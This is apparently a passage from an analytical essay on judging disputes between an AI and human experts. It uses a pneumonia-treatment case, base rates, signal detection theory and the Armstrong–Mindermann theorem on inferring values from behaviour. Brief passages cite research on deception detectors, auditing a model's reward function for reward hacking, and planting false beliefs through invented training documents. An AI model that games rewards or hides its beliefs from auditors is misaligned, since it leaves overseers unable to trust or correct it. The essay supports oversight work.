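| | Studies of a medical practice | Studies of an established practice | Reversals | Share of all studies | Share of studies of an established practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues, one journal, 2001–2010 | 1,344 | 363 | 146 | 11% | 40% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues, three journals, 2003–2017 | 3,017 | 1,644 | 396 | 13% | 24% |
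| Cancer journals, 2009–2018 | 1,542 | 495 | 64 | 4% | 13% |

One of the reversals concerns thigh-length compression stockings, which national guidelines recommended after a stroke to prevent blood clots in the legs. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, clots developed in 10% of those who wore the stockings and 10.5% of those who did not. Adverse events occurred in 5% of patients with the stockings and 1% of those without. An AI that advised against the stockings before the trial would have contradicted the guidelines and been right.

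Many reversals are less clear-cut. Herrera-Perez and colleagues generally counted a trial as negative if it failed to show that the practice was statistically superior, so a trial could miss a small benefit and still count as negative. They also looked for systematic reviews, which pool the evidence from several studies. The reviews confirmed 209 of the 396 reversals and were inconclusive on 109. The other 78 had no review.

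Selection probably distorts these rates more than the definition does. The peer reviewers of Herrera-Perez and colleagues noted that there is no point in running a trial of something already proven. Researchers test practices that somebody doubts, so the share of reversals among tested practices is likely to be higher than the share of all medical practices that don't work. Journal editors may also favour surprising results. But the peer reviewers believed that publication bias hides some reversals, and in some fields most practices have never been tested in a good trial. According to *The reversal of cardiology practices*, only 11% of the recommendations in the main American heart guidelines rest on the highest grade of evidence, and nobody knows how many of the others would hold up if tested.

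The higher rates for doubted practices apply to a practice an AI disputes only if the AI's doubts are about as well founded as those of researchers who go to the expense of a trial. The reviewer can't assume this, because it is what the reviewer is trying to find out.

The reversal rates also apply only to general practices. They are relevant if the AI objects that antibiotics do little good in mild pneumonia. But if it thinks that this patient probably doesn't have pneumonia, the doctors need to know how accurate they and the AI are at diagnosis.

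### Precedents that the US Supreme Court overruled

The rate is much lower in law. Pew Research Center's *How often does the Supreme Court overturn its own decisions?* reports that 236 of the Court's 29,202 rulings (0.8%) between its founding and its 2024 term overturned an earlier one. In the most recent 20 terms, the figure was 21 out of 1,471 (1.4%).

These figures are shares of rulings that overturned an earlier one. To find how often precedents are overturned, a reviewer needs the number of rulings that the Court later overturned, which is higher because one ruling can overturn several. Pew's breakdown of how long the overturned precedents had stood adds up to 292, or 1% of all rulings. That is only the total so far. The overturned precedents had lasted 29 years on average, and ten had lasted at least a century, so the Court will eventually overturn some recent rulings too.

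Judges are not necessarily right far more often than doctors. The Supreme Court now hears fewer than 100 cases a year out of thousands of petitions, so it never reconsiders most precedents. It also has a reason to keep precedents that it thinks are wrong. In a 1932 dissent quoted in the National Constitution Center's *A short list of overturned Supreme Court landmark decisions*, Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that in most matters it is more important for the law to be settled than for it to be settled right. He made an exception for constitutional cases, where legislators can hardly ever correct the Court.

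When the Court overrules a precedent, a later majority has disagreed with an earlier one, perhaps because it holds different beliefs about the law or its consequences, or because it weighs competing interests differently. Pew's count includes both without separating them. So an overruling is not an outcome check either, unlike the stockings trial, which measured something that both supporters and opponents of stockings cared about.

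The rate also depends on the area of law. Criminal procedure accounts for 11% of all rulings but 27% of those that overturned a precedent. About 2% of criminal procedure rulings overturned one, compared with less than 1% of rulings on economic activity. Even within one area, the Congressional Research Service considers overrulings difficult to predict, partly because the Court has never given a full list of the factors it considers.

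If an AI predicts that the Court will overrule an ordinary precedent and lawyers predict that it won't, the low overruling rate means the lawyers are much more likely to be right, before anyone considers the arguments. The rate has almost no bearing on the dispute if the AI claims only that the Court decided the earlier case wrongly.

### Forecasts of politics and of AI

Experts in some fields often have no consensus to overturn. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) recounts how the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. When experts split evenly between two incompatible forecasts, at most half can be right. Tetlock then spent about two decades collecting experts' political forecasts and scoring them against events, and found that the average expert did little better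 than chance. Selection matters here too, because researchers can score only forecasts with a clear answer by a known date. Much of what political experts are asked for, such as advice on how to handle a rival state, has no such answer.

The best AI systems now forecast almost as well as the best humans. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* put the best AI systems at a score of around 31 in July 2026, compared with 36 for top professionals, and predicted parity in about six months. The AI score is a rough extrapolation from older results, but it suggests that when a leading AI forecaster and a leading human one disagree, a reviewer should start from near even odds on which is right.

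Experts can also all be wrong in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored human forecasts about AI against 18 months of events. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated progress most. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed that by July. AI researchers did better overall but still underestimated progress. In December 2024, more than 1,000 of them gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026.

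Some forecasts have been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for the best AI score on a set of very hard mathematics problems was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Todd's forecasts also all depend on one trend. If progress had slowed in 2025, the same people might have looked too optimistic on every question, so his results are closer to one large observation than to dozens of separate ones.

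None of the forecasts Todd scored was a dispute between an AI and experts, but they matter for starting odds in two other ways. First, if a hundred experts agree because they all extrapolated from the same past, their agreement is not much stronger evidence than agreement among a few of them. Second, an estimate of an AI's accuracy goes out of date quickly, usually by becoming too low, so a reviewer who relies on last year's test of last year's model may be crediting the experts with an advantage they no longer have.

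### Where a proof can settle the matter

Starting odds matter least in fields with a quick and decisive check. The school method for multiplying two *n*-digit numbers takes about *n*² steps. Mathematicians had found much faster methods and widely believed that roughly *n* log *n* steps was the best possible. In October 2026, OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that need very slightly fewer. The earlier belief gave good reason to doubt such a result before reading it, but it hardly matters once a mathematician has checked the argument line by line.

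The doctors have nothing like this. If their patient turns out not to have pneumonia, that fits both the AI's probability of 0.05 and their own 0.20. They would need outcomes from many similar patients to tell which is more accurate, but they have to decide about this one today.

An AI's mathematical successes are also a poor guide to how likely it is to be right in other mathematical disputes. Companies announce when an AI overturns a common belief, but they have little reason to announce how many false proofs it produced along the way. To estimate the odds, a reviewer would need to count both the successes and the false proofs.

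### AI and doctors on the same cases

The most direct evidence would come from a study in which an independent panel settled only the cases where an AI and clinicians disagreed. The prominent recent comparisons measure overall accuracy instead.

In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a test of a diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in *Science*. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), a coordinating program runs a simulated panel of clinicians. The panel decides what to ask the patient and which tests to order, then revises its hypotheses as the results come in. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. General physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and internet search and 22% without, according to Park (2026), a Korean report for iNews24. On emergency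 cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

These physicians were not the experts a hospital would consult on such cases. Park, citing the news site TechCrunch, says that specialists or teams normally handle diagnoses this difficult. The cases were also simulations, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that they did not establish what would have happened to patients. Microsoft plans a hospital study.

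Another study in *Science*, from April 2026, used real cases from an emergency department in Boston. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center graded the diagnoses of an OpenAI reasoning model at three points, from the patient's arrival to admission. The model matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). Real records resemble the pneumonia case more than published puzzles do, because journals tend to publish unusual cases.

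### From accuracy rates to odds

A reviewer can use the overall accuracy of the AI and the experts to estimate who is right when they disagree. For factual questions with two possible answers, one of them right, let *a* be the share that the AI answers correctly and *e* the share that the expert consensus answers correctly. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so the AI is as likely to miss a question the experts get right as one they get wrong.

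Since there are only two answers, a disagreement means that exactly one side is right. The AI is right and the experts are wrong on a share *a*(1 − *e*) of all questions. The experts are right and the AI is wrong on a share *e*(1 − *a*). The AI's share of the disagreements is therefore

$$P(\text{AI right} \mid \text{they disagree}) = \frac{a(1-e)}{a(1-e) + e(1-a)}$$

Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and the experts 90%. Out of 100 questions, both are right on 72 and both are wrong on 2. The AI alone is right on 8 and the experts alone on 18, so they disagree on 26 questions, and the AI is right on 31% of those. An AI that is usually right can therefore be wrong in most of its disputes, because the questions both sides get right never become disputes. If the accuracies are swapped, the AI is right in 69% of disputes. If the two sides are equally accurate, it is right in 50%, however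 accurate they are.

The value of *e* should describe the consensus, which is usually more accurate than a single expert. If five doctors are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of them is right 94% of the time. Real doctors learn from the same textbooks, so their errors overlap and the true figure is lower. Still, a study that compares an AI with individual doctors will overstate how well the AI would do against a panel.

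The formula also needs a question of fact. The doctors could ask whether more than 10% of patients like this one have pneumonia, which is the point at which they would start treatment. They couldn't use "Should we treat?" because the answer depends on the decision threshold. The doctors answer yes to the factual question, while an AI that puts the probability at 5% answers no. Records of similar patients could show which answer is right.

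### When both sides make the same mistakes

The AI's errors and the experts' errors are unlikely to be independent. Language models learn from text that experts wrote, and a case with misleading symptoms can fool both a doctor and an AI. We can see the effect by keeping the two accuracy rates fixed and varying *s*, the share of questions on which both sides are wrong. The AI alone is right on a share (1 − *e*) − *s*, and the experts alone on a share (1 − *a*) − *s*. In the example, independent errors would give *s* = 0.02.

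| Both sides wrong | They disagree | AI right when they disagree (AI 80%, experts 90%) | AI right when they disagree (AI 90%, experts 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 2% (independent errors) | 26% | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 8% | 14% | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |

When the two sides share more errors, they disagree less often, and the more accurate side is right in a larger share of the remaining disputes. In the last row, the less accurate side makes every mistake the other makes plus some of its own, so it is never right in a dispute. If the two sides are equally accurate, each side's chance of being right in a dispute stays at 0.50 however much their errors overlap.

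Shared errors also make agreement less reassuring, because an inquiry prompted by disagreement would miss them. When the two sides err independently, they give the same answer on 74% of questions and are wrong on 2.7% of those. When they share errors on 5% of all questions, they agree on 80% and are wrong on more than 6% of those.

Microsoft's results allow a rough version of the same calculation. A diagnosis has many possible answers, so both sides can be wrong in different ways, and the formula gives the AI's share of the cases that exactly one side got right. With accuracy rates of 83% for the AI and 36% for the physicians, that share is 0.90 if errors are independent. Without that assumption, it is between 0.79 and 1, depending on how much the correct answers overlap. For the emergency cases, the share is 0.82 if errors are independent and between 0.73 and 1 without that assumption. On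 cases like these, a general physician who disagrees with the system is probably the one who is wrong. The figures don't extend to a panel of lung specialists, whose accuracy Microsoft did not measure.

An average rate can also mislead about a particular case. An AI may be right about 80% of chest infections overall but far fewer of those in patients with a rare immune disorder. If the doctors know their patient belongs to a group on which the AI does badly, they should use the rate for that group, even if they have to estimate it from fewer cases.

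### Starting odds for the pneumonia case

For the tests in later sections, the example uses one set of illustrative starting probabilities: 0.60 that the AI has made a reasoning error, 0.25 that its values diverge from the doctors', and 0.15 that it has superior insight. These add up to 1 because we assume each dispute has one main cause, which simplifies the mixed cases.

The formula gives the ratio of error to insight. Suppose the AI is as accurate as one good doctor, at 80%, and the panel is as accurate as a majority of five such doctors, at 94%. The AI would then be right in about a fifth of the disputes about facts. If the probability of value divergence is 0.25, the remaining 0.75 splits into about 0.15 for insight and 0.60 for error. If the doctors' shared training lowered the panel's accuracy to 90%, insight would rise to about 0.23 and error would fall to about 0.52. Error would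 still be the most likely explanation, but by a smaller margin.

The 0.25 for value divergence has no comparable source. The count of medical reversals includes practices that a trial showed did not do what doctors believed they did. A dispute in which both sides expected the same results but weighed them differently would not be counted, because no trial result could decide it. Studies of forecasts and diagnoses also exclude such disputes, because they score every answer against what happened or against a known diagnosis. Supreme Court overrulings may include many changes of values, but nobody has sorted them by cause, and they are disagreements between judges, not between people and an AI. Estimating a rate for value divergence would require past disputes in which someone had already separated differences in values from differences in belief.

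Until such a record exists, the reviewer has to use judgment, and knowing how the AI was set up can help. If the hospital has told it to cut unnecessary antibiotics, the starting figure for value divergence should go up. If the doctors have given the AI their 9-to-1 ratio in writing, the figure should go down, though not to zero, because the AI can still fail to apply it.

Reviewers can also try other figures for value divergence. At 0.10, the same one-to-four split gives 0.72 for error and 0.18 for insight. At 0.40, it gives 0.48 and 0.12. A reviewer who can't defend 0.25 against either alternative should run the tests with all three and see whether the diagnosis changes.

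## Why decisions alone cannot show whether beliefs or values differ

Decisions are easy to collect, and a reviewer can use them without trusting the AI's account of itself. But the AI's refusal to treat fits a low probability (0.05) and a high threshold (0.25) equally well, so observing it leaves the probability of value divergence at its starting value of 0.25.

### More decisions of the same kind

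Observing decisions about more patients does not necessarily help. Suppose AI A shares the doctors' threshold, but its probabilities are 0.15 lower than theirs (or zero where theirs are below 0.15). AI B shares all the doctors' probabilities but has a threshold of 0.25.

| Doctors' probability | AI A's probability | AI A's decision (threshold 0.10) | AI B's probability | AI B's decision (threshold 0.25) |
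|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0 | Do not treat | 0.08 | Do not treat |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | Do not treat | 0.20 | Do not treat |
| 0.24 | 0.09 | Do not treat | 0.24 | Do not treat |
| 0.30 | 0.15 | Treat | 0.30 | Treat |
| 0.60 | 0.45 | Treat | 0.60 | Treat |

Both AIs treat exactly those patients whose probability the doctors put above 0.25, so their decisions would match however many more patients they saw. A reviewer who doesn't know which of the two the hospital has bought should therefore hold the same odds after seeing its decisions as before. The same problem would arise if an AI cut the doctors' odds of pneumonia to a third instead of lowering their probability by a flat 15 points. It would also switch to treating at 0.25, because odds of 1 to 3 would become 1 to 9, a probability of 0.10.

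The decisions do reveal where an AI switches. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) gives a formula for how many decisions an observer needs. If the patients' probabilities of pneumonia are spread evenly from 0 to 1, it takes about 185 decisions to locate the switching point to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence. Only patients near that point help locate it, so no number of decisions would be enough if every patient either obviously had pneumonia or obviously didn't.

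To infer from the switching point how the decision-maker weighs each kind of error, though, Laidlaw and Russell have to assume that the decision-maker uses the true probabilities, or ignores information in a way the observer can describe, such as an emergency doctor who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. Assuming only that the decision-maker is close to optimal isn't enough, even with unlimited data. Economists who study human decision-makers have the same difficulty. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) explains that systematic mistakes by doctors, judges and managers are hard to find because researchers don't know the decision-makers' preferences or what information they had.

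### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the problem is much more general. They studied AI systems that learn what people want by watching them, a task known as inverse reinforcement learning. Because people are irrational in systematic ways, such a system has to work out their values and their irrationality at the same time. The proof doesn't require the decision-maker to be human, so it applies equally to a person watching an AI.

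The proof uses three objects. A *policy*, π, lists the action that the decision-maker takes in every possible situation. A *reward function*, *R*, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, and represents everything the decision-maker values. A *planner*, *p*, turns a reward function into a policy, and contains everything else, including beliefs, inferences, biases and blunders. A planner and a reward function together explain the policy if

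$$p(R) = \pi$$

Disagreement in attitude is then a difference in *R*, and disagreement in belief a difference in *p*. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, including what the decision-maker would do in situations that never arise, so more observation can't help tell the two apart.

They prove that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. The proof is to choose the planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs π. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

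Armstrong and Mindermann describe three extreme pairs, each of which reproduces any policy exactly.

| Planner | What the AI values | How it chooses | How often it fails by its own values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Doing what it does: 1 for the action in its policy, 0 for any other | Takes the action with the highest reward | Never |
| Indifferent | Nothing: 0 for every action | Follows its policy whatever the rewards are | Never, as it has nothing to lose |
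| Reversed | Not doing what it does: −1 for the action in its policy, 0 for any other | Takes the action with the lowest reward | Every time |

For the patient with suspected pneumonia, the perfect planner gives refusal a reward of 1 and treatment a reward of 0, so it refuses. The indifferent planner gives both 0 and refuses because it always refuses such patients. The reversed planner gives refusal −1 and treatment 0, and refuses because it picks the worse option. The same hospital records are therefore compatible with an AI that never makes a mistake, an AI that has no values, and an AI that gets every decision wrong.

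The reversal also works on sensible explanations. Suppose the AI tries to minimise harm to patients and weights a miss at 3 to 1. Its mirror image treats harm as good, with the same 3 to 1 weighting, but always picks the option that is worst by its own standards. The two reversals cancel, so both make the same decision about every patient.

### Why the simplest explanation need not be the true one

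Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor cannot rule out these pairs, even though the pairs look too contrived to take seriously. Scientists routinely use this rule to choose the simpler of two theories that fit the same data.

They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Any planner and reward function that explain a policy also produce it, since a program only has to apply one to the other. The policy is therefore hardly more complex than the simplest pair that explains it. And it takes very little extra code to turn a policy into one of the extreme pairs. "Give 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else" is nearly the whole program for the perfect planner's reward function. So all three extreme pairs are about as simple as any explanation can be. Reversing the signs is cheap too, which makes a sensible explanation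 and its mirror image almost equally simple. (All this assumes a programming language in which such operations are short. Someone could invent a perverse language in which they aren't.)

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the true explanation is more complex than the extreme ones. A realistic account of a person has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The extreme pairs contain no such detail. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so the policy alone can't supply this information.

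A good objection to this part of the argument is that a true explanation can be very complex and still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour. If a decision-maker really works by applying beliefs to values, the shortest program for its policy may do the same. The extreme pairs would then be slightly longer, because they have to be built from that program. The argument also seems to prove too much. One could similarly replace the laws of physics with a single law that everything happens as it did happen, but that is not a good reason to stop preferring simple laws.

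The objection weakens the conjecture, but the reviewer still can't use Occam's razor to choose between the original and its mirror image, because the two are about equally simple. The objection also assumes that the decision-maker has separate beliefs and values and applies them. Nobody has shown that a language model's advice comes from such a process, and if it doesn't, the shortest program for that advice may contain nothing that corresponds to beliefs or values.

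### Assumptions that people make without noticing

People can judge each other's motives, often with some agreement. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which values are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They argue that no amount of observation could supply these *normative assumptions*, and compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

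A doctor who sees a colleague refuse to treat a patient can reasonably assume that the colleague wants the patient to recover, and so asks what the colleague has noticed or overlooked. Making the same assumption about an AI requires justification, for reasons that Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. An observer can often guess an agent's beliefs, desires or actions from the other two. An animal probably wants food, safety and mating, so its actions reveal something about its beliefs. Researchers are uncertain about both the beliefs and the desires of a language model, and they still dispute whether it has anything like drives at all.

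### How much a small assumption can recover

Later researchers have tried to find out how little an observer needs to assume. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, simulated agents that moved around a grid towards rewards. Some were short-sighted, and others were over- or underconfident about where a move would take them. A program had to learn both the biases and the rewards from 8,000 examples of behaviour. The researchers scored it by calculating how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the rewards the program had inferred.

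When the program started from a planner trained to be rational and adjusted it to fit the behaviour, the average score was about 86%. Without that starting point, it was about 3%. Another version, which didn't assume near-rationality, scored about 90%. It was given the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 examples, so it could learn the biases from those and apply them to the rest. Both versions also assumed that an agent plans the same way across similar tasks. The agents were simple and most really were close to rational, so the scores show how well the program can do when its assumptions are correct, but not how to find correct assumptions.

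As in the version with known rewards, the doctors could give the AI practice cases that state how bad each outcome would be, learn how its decisions depart from the best ones, and look for the same departures in the disputed case. This assumes that the AI judges the practice cases by those stated values and makes the same kind of mistake in both settings.

Varying the circumstances can also help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that an observer who watches the same agent in sufficiently different environments can recover its reward function up to a constant. Their proof assumes the observer knows how the agent chooses, which is by trading reward against keeping its choices partly random. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that anyone will ever have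 a completely accurate model of how preferences lead to behaviour. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model caused large errors in the inferred rewards and a more accurate one caused smaller errors. Improving the model is therefore worthwhile even if nobody can perfect it.

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a language model. They compared the model's answers before and after it was trained to be less toxic, and estimated a range of reward functions that could explain the change. The range narrowed as they added data. But they considered only reward functions that are weighted sums of text features, and they assumed a fixed formula for turning reward into preference. If that formula is right, an auditor learns more about the reward from the narrower range, but still can't rule out a different planner with a different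 reward.

Even under strong assumptions about an AI's knowledge and goals, its past decisions may not be enough to predict its choices in a new setting. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider a medical AI that knows exactly how well two treatments work for its usual patients and aims only to improve their health. They ask which treatment it would choose for patients on a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two models of the disease fit everything the AI has done and seen. In one, the first treatment helps 20% of the new patients and the second helps 80%, while in the other the figures are 80% and 40%, so the AI's choice depends on which model it has learned. If the AI might also be pursuing something with no known link to the patients' health, Bellot and colleagues find that its past behaviour gives no information about what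 it will choose in the new setting.

### Evidence other than decisions

The theorem concerns behaviour, and a hospital can usually learn more about an AI than how it behaves. Each extra kind of evidence helps only if the hospital makes a further assumption.

*Diagnosing Physician Error* compares doctors' decisions to test for heart attacks with an algorithm's estimate of each patient's risk. It uses what happened to the patients to tell whether doctors who departed from the algorithm made mistakes or had information it lacked. The doctors tested low-risk patients who did not benefit and did not test high-risk patients, some of whom later died. A single difference in threshold can't explain this pattern, because a doctor who was merely more cautious than the algorithm would have tested more patients in both groups. Different thresholds for different patients could explain it, so concluding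 that the doctors erred requires assuming that they made much the same trade-off between unnecessary tests and missed heart attacks for everyone. In the pneumonia case, outcomes could show that 20% of such patients have the disease, but not that the AI had believed the figure was 5%.

**Stated probabilities.** If the AI gives a probability of 0.20 and still refuses to treat, its threshold seems to be above 0.20, but this follows only if it acts on the probability it states. A language model's stated probability is another output, so the theorem applies to it too. Smith and colleagues note that the best evidence of a person's real belief is an action that contradicts what the person said, and that a model that only converses takes no such actions. If an AI can order scans or prescriptions, doctors can compare those actions with what it says.

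**Training records.** DeepMind wrote AlphaGo's reward, so it knew what it had trained the program to pursue. A language model's training records show what its developers rewarded, which may differ from what the model learned. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) points out that two reward functions can produce identical outputs in training and very different behaviour in new conditions. Records of the text a model was trained on are no more reliable as a guide to its beliefs. Researchers sometimes try to plant a false belief by training a model on invented documents. Smith and colleagues cite a study by Slocum and colleagues in which this worked only some of the time, and implausible beliefs were the hardest to plant.

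Armstrong and Mindermann themselves suggest looking at a model's internals, and give the example of a poker hand. Alice has a full house, which only one unlikely pair of cards can beat, but her opponent Bob is playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that he will. If an observer could read her algorithm and found that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when this exceeds one half, the obvious explanation would be that she wants the money. But that requires the part labelled "chance of winning" to actually represent her chance of winning, and the parts of a neural network aren't labelled.

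*IR$^3$* (2026) describes one attempt on language models. Its method rebuilds the objective a model has learned as a separate network, then searches that network for features linked to reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the intended task. The auditor inspects only the reconstruction, and so has to assume that it matches the original. A more basic problem, according to *Math for AI safety* (2026), is that mathematicians have yet to define "goal" and "belief" precisely enough for someone to measure them in an AI system.

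### Writing the assumption down

Every test therefore rests on an assumption, which the reviewer can write down before seeing the result. For a test that asks the AI for its probability, the note might read: "We assume that the AI acts on the probability it states. If it doesn't, we can't infer its threshold from a stated 0.20." Anyone who later disputes the diagnosis then knows which assumption to challenge, and the doctors know what to check next.

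The notes also show when two tests are less independent than they appear. Suppose the AI states a probability of 0.20 and then explains that it refused treatment because it takes the harm of needless antibiotics seriously. Both results point to value divergence, but both depend on the assumption that the AI's words match whatever produced the decision. If that assumption is false, both results can be wrong. A test that depends on a different assumption, such as comparing the AI's decisions with patient outcomes, would add more evidence than asking the AI a third question.

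## Separating accuracy from decision threshold where outcomes become known

Once patients' outcomes are known, researchers can use signal detection theory to measure two things separately in an AI's or an expert's yes-or-no decisions. One is accuracy, meaning how well the decision-maker tells patients with pneumonia from patients without it. The other is the decision threshold, meaning how much evidence the decision-maker requires before acting.

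Radiologists learned from experience why it is useful to separate accuracy from decision threshold. In 1949 the president of their North American society pointed out that different radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes this as a disturbing mystery until it emerged that some radiologists required more evidence than others before reporting a problem.

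### Calculating the two measures

The doctors begin by listing past patients and recording whether they treated each one, whether the AI would have, and whether the patient turned out to have pneumonia. Suppose the list has 1,000 patients, of whom 200 had pneumonia (all numbers in this example are illustrative). The hit rate, *H*, is the share of those 200 that a decision-maker chooses to treat. The false-alarm rate, *FA*, is the same share for the other 800. The doctors treated 180 of the 200 and 240 of the 800, so their hit rate is 0.90 and their false-alarm rate is 0.30.

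The theory assumes that each patient presents some amount of evidence for pneumonia. The amounts form a bell curve for patients without the disease and another bell curve of the same width, further to the right, for patients with it. The decision-maker treats everyone whose evidence exceeds a cut-off.

The function *z* turns a share into a distance along such a curve, in standard deviations, the usual unit for a curve's width. Half of a bell curve lies below its middle, so *z*(0.50) is 0. About 84% lies below a point one standard deviation above the middle, so *z*(0.84) is about 1, and *z*(0.16) is about −1. The two measures are

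$$d' = z(H) - z(FA) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(FA)\,]$$

The doctors treat 90% of the patients with pneumonia, so their cut-off lies 1.282 standard deviations below the middle of that curve. They treat 30% of the others, so the same cut-off lies 0.524 standard deviations above the middle of the other curve. The distance between the two middles, *d′*, is therefore 1.806 standard deviations. A decision-maker who could not tell the groups apart would have a *d′* of 0. The doctors' *c* is −0.38, so their cut-off is 0.38 standard deviations below the halfway point between the two middles. A negative *c* indicates a readiness to treat, and a positive *c* indicates a reluctance.

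Two AIs, C and D, judge the same 1,000 patients. The last two columns show the total harm, counting each needless treatment as 1 unit and each miss as 9 units in one column and 3 in the other.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | *d′* | *c* | Harm if a miss counts 9 | Harm if a miss counts 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.81 | −0.38 | 420 | 300 |
| AI C | 0.75 | 0.13 | 1.80 | 0.23 | 554 | 254 |
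| AI D | 0.75 | 0.30 | 1.20 | −0.08 | 690 | 390 |

AI C is as accurate as the doctors but has a higher threshold for treating. The doctors' record is better under their own weights, while AI C's is better under a weighting of 3 to 1. AI D treats just as many healthy people as the doctors but misses more pneumonia, so it does worse than they do under any weighting that counts a miss as a harm. A more accurate AI could have the doctors' hit rate and AI C's false-alarm rate, which would give it a *d′* of 2.41.

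The percentage of correct decisions would have hidden all this. AI C gets 85% of the 1,000 patients right and the doctors get 74%, which makes AI C look more accurate. It scores higher only because most of the patients are healthy and it treats fewer people.

### What a difference in threshold can mean

The measure *c* is not yet the decision threshold, *t*, which is a probability. Converting one into the other requires the share of patients who have pneumonia:

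$$\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{\text{share with pneumonia}}{\text{share without}} \times e^{\,c\,d'}$$

The last term is how many times more likely the evidence at the cut-off is in a patient with pneumonia than in one without. For the doctors it is 0.505. Multiplying by 0.20/0.80 gives odds of 0.126, or a threshold of about 0.11. AI C's threshold is about 0.27. These thresholds are close to the 0.10 and 0.25 in the original example, so AI C's record is roughly what one would expect from an AI that considers a miss three times as bad as needless treatment.

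The record also fits the earlier example of an AI that shares the doctors' threshold but cuts everybody's odds of pneumonia to a third. Such an AI still ranks the patients correctly by how likely they are to be ill, and *d′* measures only the ranking. So an equal *d′* and a higher *c* could reflect either value divergence or a uniform mistake about probabilities. Asking the AI for its probabilities is one way to tell which.

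The doctors' threshold could also come from either source, though doctors sometimes deliberately treat on weak evidence. An emergency clinician in *Pneumonia diagnosis performance in the emergency department* described often treating patients "to cover in case it is pneumonia".

### Radiologists who diagnose more and miss more

The best evidence that people mistake differences in accuracy for differences in preference comes from pneumonia diagnosis. In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021) studied chest X-rays from emergency departments in the US veterans' health system between 1999 and 2015. Their main sample has 4.66 million cases and 3,199 radiologists. They counted a case as a miss when a patient left without a pneumonia diagnosis and received one within 10 days.

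Radiologists who get sicker patients will diagnose more pneumonia and perhaps miss more of it, so a fair comparison requires that patients be assigned to radiologists by chance. In these hospitals, an X-ray generally goes to whoever is on call. Chan and colleagues adjusted for the hospital, hour, weekday and month, then checked 77 characteristics of the patients and their X-ray orders. These characteristics strongly predicted whether a patient would be diagnosed with pneumonia but had little bearing on which kind of radiologist read the X-ray. The remaining imbalance was small, and the main result was stronger in the 44 hospital groups where they found no imbalance in patients' ages.

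Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th raises the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. The radiologists who diagnosed more also missed more cases, whereas they would have missed fewer if radiologists differed only in caution.

Different thresholds alone cannot explain why one radiologist both diagnoses more pneumonia and misses more of it than another. If two radiologists would rank the same patients in the same order, the one with the lower threshold diagnoses everyone the other does, plus some others. Those extra diagnoses may catch more cases, but they can't create a new miss. A radiologist who both diagnoses more and misses more must therefore be worse at telling which patients have pneumonia.

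This argument doesn't assume bell curves, but it settles fewer comparisons than *d′* does. AI C treats 166 fewer patients than the doctors and misses 30 more. A higher threshold could explain this, whether AI C's accuracy is the same as the doctors' or somewhat better or worse. A reviewer can call the two equally accurate only by relying on the assumption about the curves.

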